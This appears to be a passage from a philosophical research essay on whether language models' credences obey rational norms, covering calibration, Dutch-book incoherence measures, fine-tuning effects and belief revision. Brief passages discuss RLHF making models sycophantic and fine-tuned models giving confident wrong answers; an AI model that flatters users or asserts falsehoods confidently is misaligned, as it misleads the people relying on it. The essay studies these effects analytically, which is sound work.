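This kind of grading also weakens the argument that aiming at truth rules out contradictions. That argument assumed that a false belief does more harm than a true one does good, but here a false answer loses no points. Suppose a model has no idea whether p is true. If it answers yes to both p and not-p, it earns one point. If it answers yes to one and no to the other, it earns either two points or none, which also averages one. If it admits ignorance both times, it earns nothing. A contradiction therefore scores as well as a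 consistent guess and better than admitting ignorance. A consistent pair of answers scores better only when the model has some evidence. If p is 70% likely, for example, answering yes to p and no to not-p earns 1.4 points on average, compared with one point for the contradiction.

### Why pretraining can produce calibrated answers

A model is *calibrated* if 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and likewise for every other level of confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model that is always 70% confident and right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Unlike coherence, which concerns how a model's degrees of confidence fit together, calibration compares confidence with accuracy.

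The pretraining loss is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a model does best on average by reporting its real probabilities. Suppose the answer to a certain kind of question is "yes" 70% of the time. The table compares the pretraining loss (lower is better) with the earlier reward of one point per correct answer (higher is better).

| Probability the model gives to "yes" | Average pretraining loss | Average reward |
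|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | infinite | 0.70 |

The loss is lowest at 0.7, but the reward keeps rising until the model is certain.

This explains calibration for single tokens such as "yes", but a longer answer can have many wordings. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extend the explanation to the meaning of whole answers. Suppose that on some group of questions a model gives its most likely answer a total probability of 70%, counting every wording, but the answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the total to 60% would reduce the loss by about 0.02 per question, and pretraining should make such a simple improvement. But the model can make this change only if it can estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give that answer. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore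 expected pretrained models to be calibrated when they answered at once, but not necessarily when they reasoned step by step first.

Hofweber and colleagues can accept this explanation, because the loss still rewards only matching the text. Pretrained models can be calibrated about the facts because most text about those facts is accurate, so their calibration doesn't show that truth is the standard for their states.

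### Calibration before and after fine-tuning

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 experiments, using trivia and mathematics questions and models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each question they collected 50 answers, grouped those with the same meaning using another language model or a simple program, and took the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. Nearly all the pretrained models, including the smallest, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Many fine-tuned models were overconfident.

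They also compared three models from one lineage: pretrained Mistral-7B, a version with supervised fine-tuning, and that version after direct preference optimization. The preference-tuned version was badly calibrated, and the other two were better. This fits the theory, because supervised fine-tuning uses the same proper loss as pretraining, while preference optimization does not.

Reasoning step by step also harmed calibration in mathematics, even in pretrained models. On school-level problems, these models were *underconfident*. Their most common answer was almost always right, but many attempts gave other answers.

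In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) counted confident errors on 22,267 factual questions, defining an answer as confident if its tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. These are the results for the lineage from Llama 3.1 8B to Tülu 3, with the last column calculated from the other two.

| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
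|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| Direct preference optimization | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| Verifiable rewards | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

Each stage made the model confident more often and increased the share of its confident answers that were wrong. The exact figures may be unreliable, because the paper's tables give different error counts for some models and conflict on whether fine-tuning raised or lowered accuracy.

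In this lineage, confident errors increased after supervised fine-tuning, even though it uses a proper loss. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the loss penalizing spread-out probabilities, but pretraining uses the same loss. The increase more likely occurred because a proper loss trains a model to match whatever text it learns from. If the answers in the fine-tuning data are nearly always definite, the model learns to give definite answers, even to questions it can't answer.

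Supervised fine-tuning can improve calibration if developers choose the examples for that purpose. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on the same data with supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning. For tasks with a fixed set of answers, they measured confidence as the probability of the model's chosen answer divided by the total probability of all the allowed answers. For open-ended tasks, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and divided the probability of "yes" by the total for "yes" and "no". This second measure has the same form as the approximation to MAC that Hofweber and colleagues suggest. Over seven tasks of both kinds, supervised fine-tuning cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.163 to 0.034, while the other two methods made the model's confidence less reliable. *Balancing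 Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) reports a similar trade-off, in which reinforcement learning improved accuracy more than supervised fine-tuning did but left models overconfident.

Confidence can also become more informative while a model reasons. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained versions of one model on the same mathematics problems and measured confidence by how concentrated the probabilities for the next token were. They then checked how often a problem the model could solve got higher confidence than one it could not, where guessing would score 0.5. Before reasoning, the version trained with verifiable rewards scored 0.32, so it tended to be more confident about the problems it would fail. When Li and colleagues used its confidence after reasoning to keep only the top tenth of its attempts, and took the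 most common answer among them, accuracy rose from 57.4% to 62.8%. The same procedure lowered the accuracy of the version trained with supervised fine-tuning from 59.8% to 54.4%. An experimenter's estimate of a model's credence may therefore depend on whether the model has reasoned yet.

Fine-tuned models may have beliefs despite these results, since overconfident people have beliefs too. But the results weaken one argument that these models ought to obey probabilism, namely that their training aims at accurate credences. It is also hard to tell how far the findings extend to the leading commercial models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports they checked, which covered nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

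### Training that rewards truth more directly

Verifiable rewards provide the best case that fine-tuning aims at truth. A program that checks whether 7 × 8 is 56 will reject 54 however many people believe it, so raters' mistakes and preferences have no effect. Shapira and colleagues argue that if such a reward favors a false answer, someone has specified the check badly, whereas a reward learned from raters may do so because the raters do.

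Fine-tuning also seems to make models more truthful in some respects. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that RLHF and similar methods reduce common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about their paper, reports that GPT-5 makes up significantly fewer answers than earlier models.

Developers can reward accurate confidence as well. Suppose a model gives an answer and states a confidence q, and let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A simple reward is

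$$c - (q - c)^2$$

which subtracts a Brier score from the point for a correct answer. If the answer has a 70% chance of being right, the model earns 0.49 on average by stating 0.7 but only 0.40 by stating 1. In general, an answer with probability p of being right earns at most p², so the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be true. Joyce's argument for probabilism applies more naturally to stated credences that a model learned in this way than to the word probabilities of a model rewarded only for correct answers.

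*CALIBER* (2026) trains models to state their confidence both before and after reasoning. It scores the later statement against whether that attempt was right, and the earlier one against the results of a group of attempts. The earlier statement is harder to train because the rewards for the later statement and for correct answers vary much more and overwhelm the earlier one's signal. Without a separate first stage of training, the model soon used only a handful of confidence values.

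Honesty training can also change how a model responds when it is unsure or the user is wrong. Kalai and colleagues propose telling models the penalty for a mistake. For example, a correct answer might score 1 point, "I don't know" 0 and a wrong answer −9. Answering then scores higher on average than "I don't know" only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right. An answer that is 95% likely to be right averages 0.5 points, and one that is 80% likely averages −1. They propose this for evaluations, but developers could use the same scoring in training. Shapira and colleagues subtract a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop RLHF from making the model more sycophantic.

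### Whether truth-training comes in degrees

Fine-tuning can reward truth along with other things. The model in the earlier example starts with a probability of 0.3 for the true answer, and β is 0.5. If the reward is 1 unit for truth plus 1.5 for agreeing with the user, the trained model gives the true answer with probability 0.76 when the user has expressed no opinion, 0.98 when the user believes the truth, and 0.14 when the user believes the falsehood. It would be misleading to call this model simply truth-trained or not truth-trained.

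But a standard of correctness does not obviously come in degrees, since a state either is defective when false or isn't. The natural way to reconcile these points is to apply the standard to particular states. Training might make truth the standard for a state that encodes whether p, and agreement the standard for a state that encodes what the user wants to hear. A model would then be more truth-trained the more of its states had truth as their standard.

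Whether fine-tuning aims at truth may also depend on the subject. Developers can check arithmetic and computer programs automatically, but they often have to rely on raters for personal advice. Fine-tuning can make a model worse at some tasks and not at others. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) tested pretrained and fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 on forecasting simulated epidemics, which grew exponentially until an intervention ended the growth. Fine-tuning made the error in long-range forecasts at least ten times larger for 41% of the epidemics with the 70-billion-parameter model and 63% with the 405-billion-parameter model. It did not cause such harm when growth was steady and linear.

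If truth is a standard only in some domains, coherence norms apply only in those domains. A model could then be irrational when it contradicts itself about a sum, but neither rational nor irrational when it contradicts itself about the release dates of two films. That would be odd, since the contradictions look so alike.

Hofweber and colleagues could reply that training acts on general mechanisms. Human eyes evolved before there were traffic lights, but someone who sees a red light as green has still misperceived it. Similarly, if rewards for checkable answers strengthened a mechanism the model uses to recall facts of every kind, truth could be the standard for what it recalls about films too. Mendozza and Søgaard's finding that some internal directions separate truth from falsehood across subjects partly supports this reply. But if a model learned separate methods for arithmetic and for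 films, rewarding correct sums would not make truth the standard for its states about films.

### Whether base models are still only pretrained

Researchers usually call a model a *base model* if it has not yet had supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Hofweber and colleagues use "pretrained model" more narrowly, because they allow that training on text chosen for its truth could give a model beliefs. Some current base models fall between the two descriptions. Yang and colleagues note that developers sometimes add a midtraining stage on a smaller set of higher-quality text.

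Higher-quality text is not necessarily truer. A developer might choose text because it is well written, resembles a textbook or improves test scores, and an elegant essay with a false conclusion could meet all of those criteria. If a developer selects text only for such qualities, the function of the model's states is still to predict that text, and Hofweber and colleagues' argument implies that the model has no beliefs.

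Some methods of selecting training data depend on truth. To train their supervised version, Li and colleagues collected solutions from a stronger model and kept only those with a correct final answer. If a developer used solutions like these in midtraining, the base model would learn from text selected for correct answers. On Hofweber and colleagues' account, it might then have beliefs about mathematics before any fine-tuning, even though it had been trained only by next-token prediction.

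Unchecked synthetic text is a weaker case. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that an overconfident model produces confident errors, which the next model learns. A base model trained on such text might sound like a truthful assistant because it predicts well what an assistant writes.

Even a model that learned only from true text would make false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a calibrated pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Truth can still be the standard for the model's states, since a standard can apply to states that fail to meet it. But a low error rate is therefore a poor test of whether developers selected the text for truth.

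This matters for experiments that compare base models with fine-tuned ones. If a base model turned out to be highly coherent, the cause might be pretraining in general or the selected text in its last stages. To tell which, experimenters need to know what text the model was trained on. The training data for OLMo 3 and SmolLM3 is public, but the pretraining text of Llama 3.1, the base model for Tülu 3, is not.

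## How coherent pretrained and fine-tuned models are

Pretrained and fine-tuned models both contradict themselves, so comparing them requires a measure of how incoherent each one is. For probabilities, experimenters can use how much money someone could be sure of winning by betting against the model.

### Measuring incoherence with bets

In 1937 the mathematician Bruno de Finetti published a theorem about Dutch books, which are sets of bets that are certain to lose someone money. A person's probabilities for a finite collection of events allow a Dutch book against them if and only if those probabilities break the axioms of probability. An experimenter can therefore test for coherence without knowing which events happened.

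Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, treat a model's stated probabilities as prices. If the model gives an event a probability of 0.40, a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens costs $0.40, and a bettor may buy or sell such tickets. The measure of incoherence is the largest profit the bettor can guarantee per ticket:

$$\max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1} \; \min_j \; \sum_i b_i \,(M_{ij} - p_i)$$

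Here $p_i$ is the stated probability of event i, and $b_i$ is the number of tickets on it, which is negative if the bettor sells. $M_{ij}$ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise. The minimum picks out the worst outcome for the bettor, and the maximum picks out the bets that do best in their worst outcome.

In one of their examples, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a stock's next daily return would fall in a range just below zero, 0.3833 that it would fall in a range just above zero, and 0.8167 that it would fall in either. The ranges don't overlap, so the third number should have been 0.7833. A bettor can buy one ticket on each range and sell one on the combination.

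| Where the return falls | Ticket on the lower range | Ticket on the upper range | Ticket sold on either range | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower range | +0.6000 | −0.3833 | −0.1833 | +0.0334 |
| Upper range | −0.4000 | +0.6167 | −0.1833 | +0.0334 |
| Neither | −0.4000 | −0.3833 | +0.8167 | +0.0334 |

The bettor wins $0.0334 whatever happens. The bets involve three tickets, so the profit is about 0.011 per ticket.

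This profit also measures how far the probabilities are from being coherent. To remove the Dutch book, at least one of the three numbers has to change by 0.011 or more. For the MAC credences of 0.75 in p and 0.35 in not-p, the profit is 0.05, which is how much each credence differs from its value in the nearest coherent pair, 0.70 and 0.30.

The score depends on the questions, because adding events can raise the guaranteed profit but never lower it. Two models' scores can therefore be compared only if both models answered the same questions.

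### Fifteen models forecasting stock returns

In their September 2026 study, Andrews and Sarkar drew 100 stock-days, each a single stock on one date in late 2025. They gave a model the stock's previous 60 daily returns but not its name. They divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges and asked for the probability of all 14 events that combine them, such as a return in the first or third range. They asked each question in a separate session, as if it came from a different user.

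The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Rounding could explain a profit of at most 0.00005. The 15 models differed much less in accuracy, with average Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two rankings.

Part of this correlation follows from the geometry behind Joyce's accuracy argument. Replacing incoherent probabilities with the nearest coherent ones improves the total Brier score by at least the square of the guaranteed profit, whichever events occur. For Mistral Small 3.2, the improvement is at least 0.199² / 14, or about 0.003 per event, about a seventh of the gap between the most and least accurate models. The rest must have another explanation. More capable models may be better at both tasks, and some models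 may also have learned the actual returns from training text written after the test dates.

Developers had fine-tuned all 15 models before release, including the Claude, Gemini and GPT models. The hundredfold range is therefore among fine-tuned models, so we can infer little about how coherent a model's forecasts will be from the fact that it is fine-tuned.

### How the question changes the result

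Andrews and Sarkar studied what affects incoherence using GPT-OSS-120B, which early tests had suggested was unusually coherent. In one experiment, they added a short note in which the person requesting the forecast mentioned, for example, drinking coffee that morning or having a phone battery at 70%. Most notes made the forecasts significantly less coherent, and some increased the guaranteed profit about tenfold. The largest increases came from a note expressing optimism about the stock and one in which the person admitted knowing little about forecasting but guessed 70%.

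A number in the note could do this by pulling probabilities towards it. If every probability moved a tenth of the way towards 0.70, for example, probabilities of 0.40 for an event and 0.60 for its negation would become 0.43 and 0.61, which add up to 1.04. But the note about coffee contained no number, so this can't be the whole explanation.

Asking about all 14 events in a single query removed nearly all the incoherence. Averaging five answers to each separate question helped only a little, because the model gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions. So the incoherence was mostly stable, and it appeared when the related questions were asked separately.

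Whether this result shows incoherence depends on who the believer is. If the believer is the virtual instance, the model as it runs in one conversation, GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts are almost perfectly coherent, because each separate session contains only one forecast and the session with all 14 contains hardly any incoherence. If the believer is the model, the separate sessions reveal incoherent credences. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, assume that the model is the believer. They argue that if you ask someone about rain in one conversation and about rain and cold in another, the answers must still obey the laws of probability.

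The result also fits Worsnip's view that believing something involves a disposition to revise the belief when a contradiction becomes plain. But the model did not revise anything in this experiment. It may have just made a list of numbers add up, as someone filling in a form might do without having an opinion about any of them.

The method used to measure a model's probabilities matters too. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) gave Qwen3.8-27B short texts with three possible labels, and asked it both whether each label applied and whether it did not. They measured the model's confidence from the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word, which is nearly the approximation to MAC that Hofweber and colleagues suggest, and also by asking it to write down a probability.

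| Method | Average distance of the two probabilities from a sum of 1 | Typical direction |
|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities | 0.293 | Sum too low |
| Written probabilities | 0.122 | Sum too high |

With word probabilities, the model rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. An experimenter using MAC would therefore judge the model more than twice as incoherent as an experimenter using its written answers would, and would find an error in the opposite direction. A fair comparison of a pretrained model with a fine-tuned one must use the same method for both, but fine-tuning may change which method works better.

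### Before and after fine-tuning

Matta and colleagues report a result that looks like a comparison of this kind. They tested whether models' confidence follows the multiplication rule for probabilities. For example, one can work out where the director of *Fight Club* was born by first identifying the director and then recalling that person's country of birth. A model that is 90% confident about the first step, and 80% confident about the second given the first, should be 72% confident about the whole question. They measured confidence by how often 16 attempts gave the same answer. The confidence of Nemotron, a version of Llama 3.1 70B with additional RLHF, departed from the rule by 15% more than that of the Llama model they compared it with.

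But the Llama model had almost certainly already been fine-tuned. The paper lists nine models for these comparisons, all instruction-tuned or reasoning models. The starting model's scores on calibration and on telling right answers from wrong ones are also identical to those the paper reports for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. So the result seems to compare a fine-tuned model with one that had more preference training. Matta and colleagues themselves call the effect of RLHF on coherence an open question.

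Coherent beliefs can also fail the multiplication test. Someone who wrongly thinks that Steven Spielberg directed *Fight Club* can still be certain, and right, that its director was born in the United States. Their confidence in the final answer may reasonably be higher than the product of their confidence in each step. Some of the deviation that Matta and colleagues measured may be harmless in this way.

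*Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares the pretrained Llama 2 7B with its fine-tuned chat version. It tests a simpler requirement, that a model should give the same distribution of answers to questions with the same meaning, such as "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" and "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?" The researchers collected 12 answers to each of 1,000 questions from two datasets, spread across several wordings of the question, and calculated how much of the variation in answers came from the change of wording.

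| Dataset | Indifferent to wording | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 16.7% | 34.0% | 38.0% |
| Natural Questions | 16.7% | 25.5% | 32.1% |

These figures are for two wordings with six answers to each. The first column would be above zero even for a model that ignored the wording, because its samples would differ slightly by chance. On both datasets, wording accounted for more of the chat model's variation than of the base model's. The base model's uncertainty also better predicted which of its answers were wrong. Cox and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning may have made the model depend more on the exact words of a question.

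Fine-tuning could also raise the chat model's score without making the model more sensitive to wording, because it often makes answers to the same wording less varied. Suppose changes of wording contribute 2 units of variation and chance contributes 4, so wording accounts for a third of the total. If fine-tuning reduces the chance variation to 3 and leaves the effect of wording unchanged, wording's share rises to 40%, and the score rises with it.

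In a different test, fine-tuning improved coherence in some models. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports how models from six families judged negated statements, such as "Paris is not in Italy". The base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus answered "False" to almost every one, whether it was true or not. Supervised fine-tuning corrected this, and later training preserved the correction. Gemma 3 followed the same pattern. But the base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already judged the negated statements perfectly, and further training left Qwen3 unchanged and made OLMo 3 slightly worse.

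The study also used linear probes on the models' internal activity. In OLMo 2 and Apertus, the probes separated true negated statements from false ones almost perfectly both before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have changed how the models used information they already had. A base model that rejects both "Paris is in Italy" and "Paris is not in Italy" gives inconsistent answers, but its internal state may still correctly distinguish the two.

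These comparisons test different requirements on different models, so they don't show whether fine-tuning generally increases or decreases coherence. Running Andrews and Sarkar's test on a base model and each of its fine-tuned versions could provide a more direct comparison. Base models usually need worked examples before they reliably answer with a number, so all versions should receive the same examples.

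### Training on outcomes

If aiming at truth leads to coherence, training that rewards accurate forecasts should reduce incoherence even when it doesn't reward coherence itself. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence for this in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*. They used language models to generate about 52,000 questions from news articles, such as who would become the prime minister of Ukraine by a certain date. The model they trained gave an answer and a probability that the answer was right. The reward combined accuracy with a Brier score.

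They graded each forecast separately, so the reward never depended on whether two forecasts were consistent with each other. They then tested the model with checks from *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), which compare forecasts for logically related events. Training made the model's long-term forecasts much more consistent.

Correcting incoherence directly has had narrower effects. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* describes a program that adjusts a model's forecasts to remove one kind of inconsistency. The adjusted forecasts did better on the check for that kind of inconsistency, but they did not reliably do better on other checks or become more accurate. By contrast, Chandak and colleagues found gains on checks they had not trained for.

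Their result suggests that more training for truth can make a fine-tuned model more coherent on the whole. They still didn't compare a pretrained model with a truth-trained one, because they started from a version of Qwen3-8B that its developers had already fine-tuned to reason.

### What a violation can show

A norm can apply to something that fails to meet it. People's probability judgments are systematically incoherent. For instance, when people judge three or more alternatives of which exactly one must be true, their probabilities tend to add up to more than 1. Few philosophers conclude from this that coherence norms don't apply to people. By the same reasoning, Mistral Small 3.2 could have beliefs and be very irrational.

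Meeting a norm also does not prove that the norm applies. If a spreadsheet calculates the chance of a dry day as one minus the chance of rain, nobody can ever make a Dutch book against those two numbers. Yet nobody thinks the spreadsheet would be irrational if someone typed in the wrong formula.

The first point is less simple for Herrmann and Levinstein and for interpretationists, who treat severe incoherence as a sign that a system has no beliefs on the subject. They might say this about Mistral Small 3.2's forecasts, but not about GPT-OSS-120B's. They wouldn't decide from either score alone, because they also consider how the model uses its forecasts. Smolin and Wilder's tests are more relevant to that question, because they examine whether one degree of belief predicts many decisions.

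Hofweber and colleagues hold that whether the coherence norm applies to a model depends on the purpose of its training, so the norm would apply to a model trained for truth even if that model were extremely incoherent. On their view, a Dutch-book score helps to answer only the last of their three questions, whether a model lives up to the norms that apply to it.

A violation might also come from faulty measurement. Matta and colleagues explain that a failed test shows only that the model's beliefs are incoherent, that the experimenter has measured them wrongly, or both. The same caution applies to studies that compare a model's probabilities with its actions. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* derives conditions under which reported probabilities can't be the true beliefs of any rational agent, and applies them to medical diagnosis. If a model fails that test, it may be irrational, or its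 beliefs may differ from the probabilities it reports.

### Knowing a norm and being bound by it

The sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" can be true, but it would be absurd to assert. It can be true because it often rains without a particular person believing it. The philosopher G. E. Moore discussed this puzzle in 1942, and philosophers usually explain it by pointing out that people who assert something present themselves as believing it.

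Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 12 language models on 200 sentences of this kind, attributed to a speaker called Robin. Like people, the models judged that the sentences made less sense than ordinary ones but more sense than flat contradictions. Rewording the sentences made them no more acceptable to the models. But when Robin was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet and adding a comment, the models accepted the sentences more often, by an average of 53 percentage points with step-by-step reasoning and 40 without. This is the right response, because reading something aloud does not imply believing it.

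Zheng and colleagues then tested whether the models reached these judgments by thinking about what a speaker in Robin's position could say. They described Robin's evidence and beliefs to the models and asked which sentences she could say. Separately, they gave the models a sentence and asked what state Robin could be in if she said it. The two sets of answers did not match. For example, when Robin's evidence indicated that p but she did not believe it, the models had her deny p, yet they also judged that a speaker in that state might say "p, but I don't believe that". Their written reasoning often relied on remembered facts about the paradox, and some models mentioned Moore by name in over 89% of cases.

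Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than as a requirement on speakers. A model can therefore describe a norm accurately without being guided by it, just as an anthropologist can describe table manners they don't follow. The researchers asked the models about Robin's assertions, so the study doesn't show how often the models avoid such sentences in their own assertions.

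### When inconsistent text excuses inconsistent answers

Hofweber and colleagues think a model fine-tuned for truth ought to be coherent but also to match its contradictory pretraining text. When the model contradicts itself, it may be failing to be coherent or correctly matching that text, so it is hard to measure how rational it is.

Experimenters could rule out the second explanation if they knew that the pretraining text was consistent, but nobody can check this for text from the internet. Even for simple logical formulas, no known method can quickly decide in every case whether a large set is consistent, and ordinary sentences are harder to check.

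Text can lead to contradictions even if each author is consistent. Suppose three authors disagree about the order in which three films came out.

| Author | First film | Second film | Third film |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three authors believe that A came before B, two believe that B came before C, and two believe that C came before A. A model that always gave the majority's answer would give three answers that can't all be true. But a model that gave each claim a probability of 2/3 would be coherent, because those probabilities follow from treating the three authors' orders as equally likely.

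Disagreement between consistent authors can therefore excuse contradictory yes-or-no answers more easily than incoherent probabilities. It excuses incoherent probabilities only if the model's answers to different questions reflect different authors. This could happen if one website mostly discusses whether A came before B and another mostly discusses whether B came before A. Tests that use probabilities reduce but don't remove the problem Hofweber and colleagues describe.

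In an early study, *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, Betz and Richardson (2023) trained 60 small models from scratch on an artificial language that could only describe the order of 200 objects. Each model's training text came from 15 simulated authors who were individually consistent but disagreed with one another. To measure a model's credence that one object came before another, Betz and Richardson hid the word for "before" or "after" and recorded the probability the model gave each word.

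After pretraining, the models' credences in a claim and its negation added up to about 1. This is weak evidence of coherence, because both credences came from one distribution over the same hidden word. The models violated the multiplication rule, and their credences changed when the same information came in a different order. Some also failed over 15% of the transitivity tests. To pass, a model's credence that A came before C had to be at least the product of its credences that A came before B and that B came before C.

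A model can fail the transitivity test without being incoherent. With the three authors above, the credence that A came before C should be 1/3, which is less than the product of the other two credences, 4/9, so coherent credences fail the test. Betz and Richardson acknowledge that the transitivity requirement is not a law of probability. The other failures are harder to excuse by pointing to disagreement between authors.

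They then had each model write texts based on claims it held strongly, and trained it on those texts along with some of the original ones. After 300 rounds, the models' credences came much closer to obeying the multiplication rule and depended less on the order of the information. The models also violated transitivity less often. The procedure did not reward the models for being right about the objects. Since training a model on its own text can make it more coherent, greater coherence after fine-tuning is not enough to show that the model has come to aim at truth.

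### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Hofweber and colleagues propose pretraining models on artificial text whose consistency experimenters can control. A full test of their view would also need to vary the later training.

1. Invent a world with several hundred towns, and write two collections of text about it. Both contain the same share of false sentences. In the first collection the false sentences agree with one another, for example because every author puts a certain town in the same wrong place. In the second they conflict.
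2. Pretrain identical models on the two collections.
3. Give some copies of each model no further training. Train others to give true answers about half of the towns, with a Brier score for their confidence. Train a third group for the same length of time to answer in a certain style, with no reward for truth.
4. Measure the guaranteed profit from betting against each model's probabilities for the towns that the later training did not cover.

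Keeping the number of false sentences equal matters because otherwise the consistent text would probably also be more accurate, and the experimenters couldn't tell whether consistency or accuracy had affected the models. The style training controls for effects that any fine-tuning might have, such as making a model's answers more uniform.

| Possible result | Most natural explanation |
|---|---|
| Before further training, only models that learned from conflicting text are incoherent | The incoherence comes from the text |
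| Models that learned from consistent text are just as incoherent | The text is not to blame |
| Training for truth reduces incoherence more than training for style | Training for truth has an effect of its own |
| Both kinds of training reduce it equally | Something other than truth is responsible |

Hase and colleagues carried out part of this program by pretraining a model on partly artificial text. Hofweber and colleagues report that the model's probabilities appeared to track how incoherent its training text was, and they take this largely as a sign that rational norms are effective. But the same result would be expected from a model that simply learned its text well. Comparing models with and without training for truth would help decide between these explanations.

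If training for truth made no difference for the towns it did not cover, Hofweber and colleagues could still say that the norm applies to the trained models and that the models fail to meet it. But they would have to explain why a standard that supposedly governs all of a model's beliefs affected only the ones its developers had checked. The result would fit better with the suggestion that truth is a standard only for the states that training acted on.

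## Whether rational norms govern how models change their beliefs

Logical consistency and probabilism concern the beliefs someone has at one time. People also criticize each other for how they change their minds, for example for ignoring a test result or giving up a well-supported opinion after one rude remark. Hofweber and colleagues think norms for changing beliefs do not yet apply to language models, even those trained for truth.

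### Bayes' rule and the AGM postulates

For credences, the standard norm on change is conditionalization. Bayes' theorem gives the credence in p that it requires after someone learns e:

$$cr_{new}(p) = \frac{cr(e \mid p)\,cr(p)}{cr(e \mid p)\,cr(p) + cr(e \mid \neg p)\,cr(\neg p)}$$

Suppose a coding agent has a credence of 0.2 that a bug is in a certain file. It expects a test to fail with probability 0.9 if the bug is there and 0.3 if it is elsewhere. The test fails, so its credence should rise to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.24), or about 0.43.

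The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the same calculation as dropping every possibility that the evidence rules out and scaling up the probabilities of the rest by a common factor. *Conditionalization*, a chapter for a companion to epistemology, bases the norm on the idea that learning should reflect past suppositions. An agent that jumped from 0.2 to 0.9 would violate the norm, even if its credences were coherent both before and after the test.

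The best-known norms for revising full beliefs come from a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, whose initials give the AGM model its name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) lists six basic postulates for adding a new claim to a set of beliefs:

- **Closure.** The revised set contains everything that follows logically from it.
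- **Success.** The revised set contains the new claim.
- **Inclusion.** The revised set contains nothing that doesn't follow from the old beliefs and the new claim together.
- **Vacuity.** If the new claim is consistent with the old beliefs, the revision only adds the claim and its consequences.
- **Consistency.** The revised set is consistent unless the new claim contradicts itself.
- **Extensionality.** Logically equivalent claims lead to the same revision.

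These postulates often permit several revisions. Hase and colleagues give the example of learning that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots. One could conclude that both are American, both are Canadian, or both come from somewhere else, and there is no agreed method for choosing.

### Changes from outside

Hofweber and colleagues give two reasons why norms on belief change do not yet apply to language models. First, conditionalization is a response to evidence, and it is unclear what a model's evidence would be. Second, when developers fine-tune or edit a model, they alter its beliefs from outside, so the model isn't responding to reasons.

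Hofweber and colleagues say that when a truth-trained model is edited, no norm governs the change, but coherence norms still apply to the resulting state. Similarly, if a surgeon could implant the belief that Vienna is in Portugal, the patient would not have reasoned badly. But if the patient still believed that Vienna is in Austria, the two beliefs would conflict, regardless of how the new one was acquired.

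This is plausible for editing, but a model's answers also change while its parameters stay fixed. If a user pastes in a medical report, the user chooses the text, but the model's processing determines how the text affects its answers. People also get evidence from outside themselves, so a change in a model's answers is not non-rational just because it has an outside source.

### Whether text in the context is evidence

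A model's *context* is the text it can draw on as it writes, including the conversation, documents and the results of tools it has used. Hofweber and colleagues say that people get evidence by observing the world or from what others tell them. They argue that language models lack perception, but they don't explain why a document or a user's message couldn't inform a model as testimony informs a person. A failed software test is an even better candidate for evidence, because the result depends on the program.

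A defender could reply that text is evidence only for a system that uses it to find out how things are. If a passage begins "The Space Needle is in London", a pretrained model has to predict how it continues, and the opening may just suggest a novel or a careless author. A truth-trained model reading the same sentence ought to consider whether it is true. If so, Hofweber and colleagues' own distinction gives a reason to think norms on change apply to truth-trained models that read documents, not only to some future kind of model.

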